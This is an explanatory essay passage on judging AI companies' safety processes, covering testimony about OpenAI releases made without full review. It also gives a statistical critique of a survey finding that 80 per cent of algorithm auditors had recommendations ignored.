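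Judging the procedure rather than the outcome avoids some of the problem of hindsight. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher, did this when she testified about the test in India. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents and know that people were following its safety processes reliably, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took the same view of the claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the claim was true, but his argument doesn't depend on either fact.

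Judging a release by whether the company followed its procedure works well for the test in India, where Microsoft skipped a step, but less well for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI largely followed its process for that update, with automated tests, expert consultation and an A/B test before the decision to release, yet it had to withdraw the model within days.

### The survey of auditors

A survey can include warnings that never became scandals. Ali and colleagues cite the finding that 80 per cent of auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. It comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), for which Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten.

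This does not mean that companies ignored 80 per cent of recommendations. An auditor counts towards the figure after a single disappointment. Suppose every auditor has made ten recommendations and companies ignore each one with a probability of 15 per cent. The share of auditors with at least one ignored recommendation would be:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

The result would be the same if companies had ignored every recommendation from four-fifths of the auditors and followed every recommendation from the rest. The share of recommendations ignored could therefore be anywhere from 8 per cent, if each of those auditors had only one of their ten ignored, to 80 per cent.

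The sample also only roughly matches reviewers at AI companies. Some auditors are academics or journalists who examine a system without the company's cooperation, and a company has less reason to follow their advice than its own staff's. Some recommendations may have been bad, or the company may have found a better fix.

Newer figures are hard to find. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and *The New York Times* to 15 people at Google and Microsoft, but reporters seek out people who have something to report, so these interviews can't show how often releases go ahead despite warnings. A good survey would ask each reviewer what the company did before launch about each of their last five serious recommendations.

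Two Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for some work at Google Cloud and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Any count of ignored recommendations would therefore leave out products that nobody reviewed.
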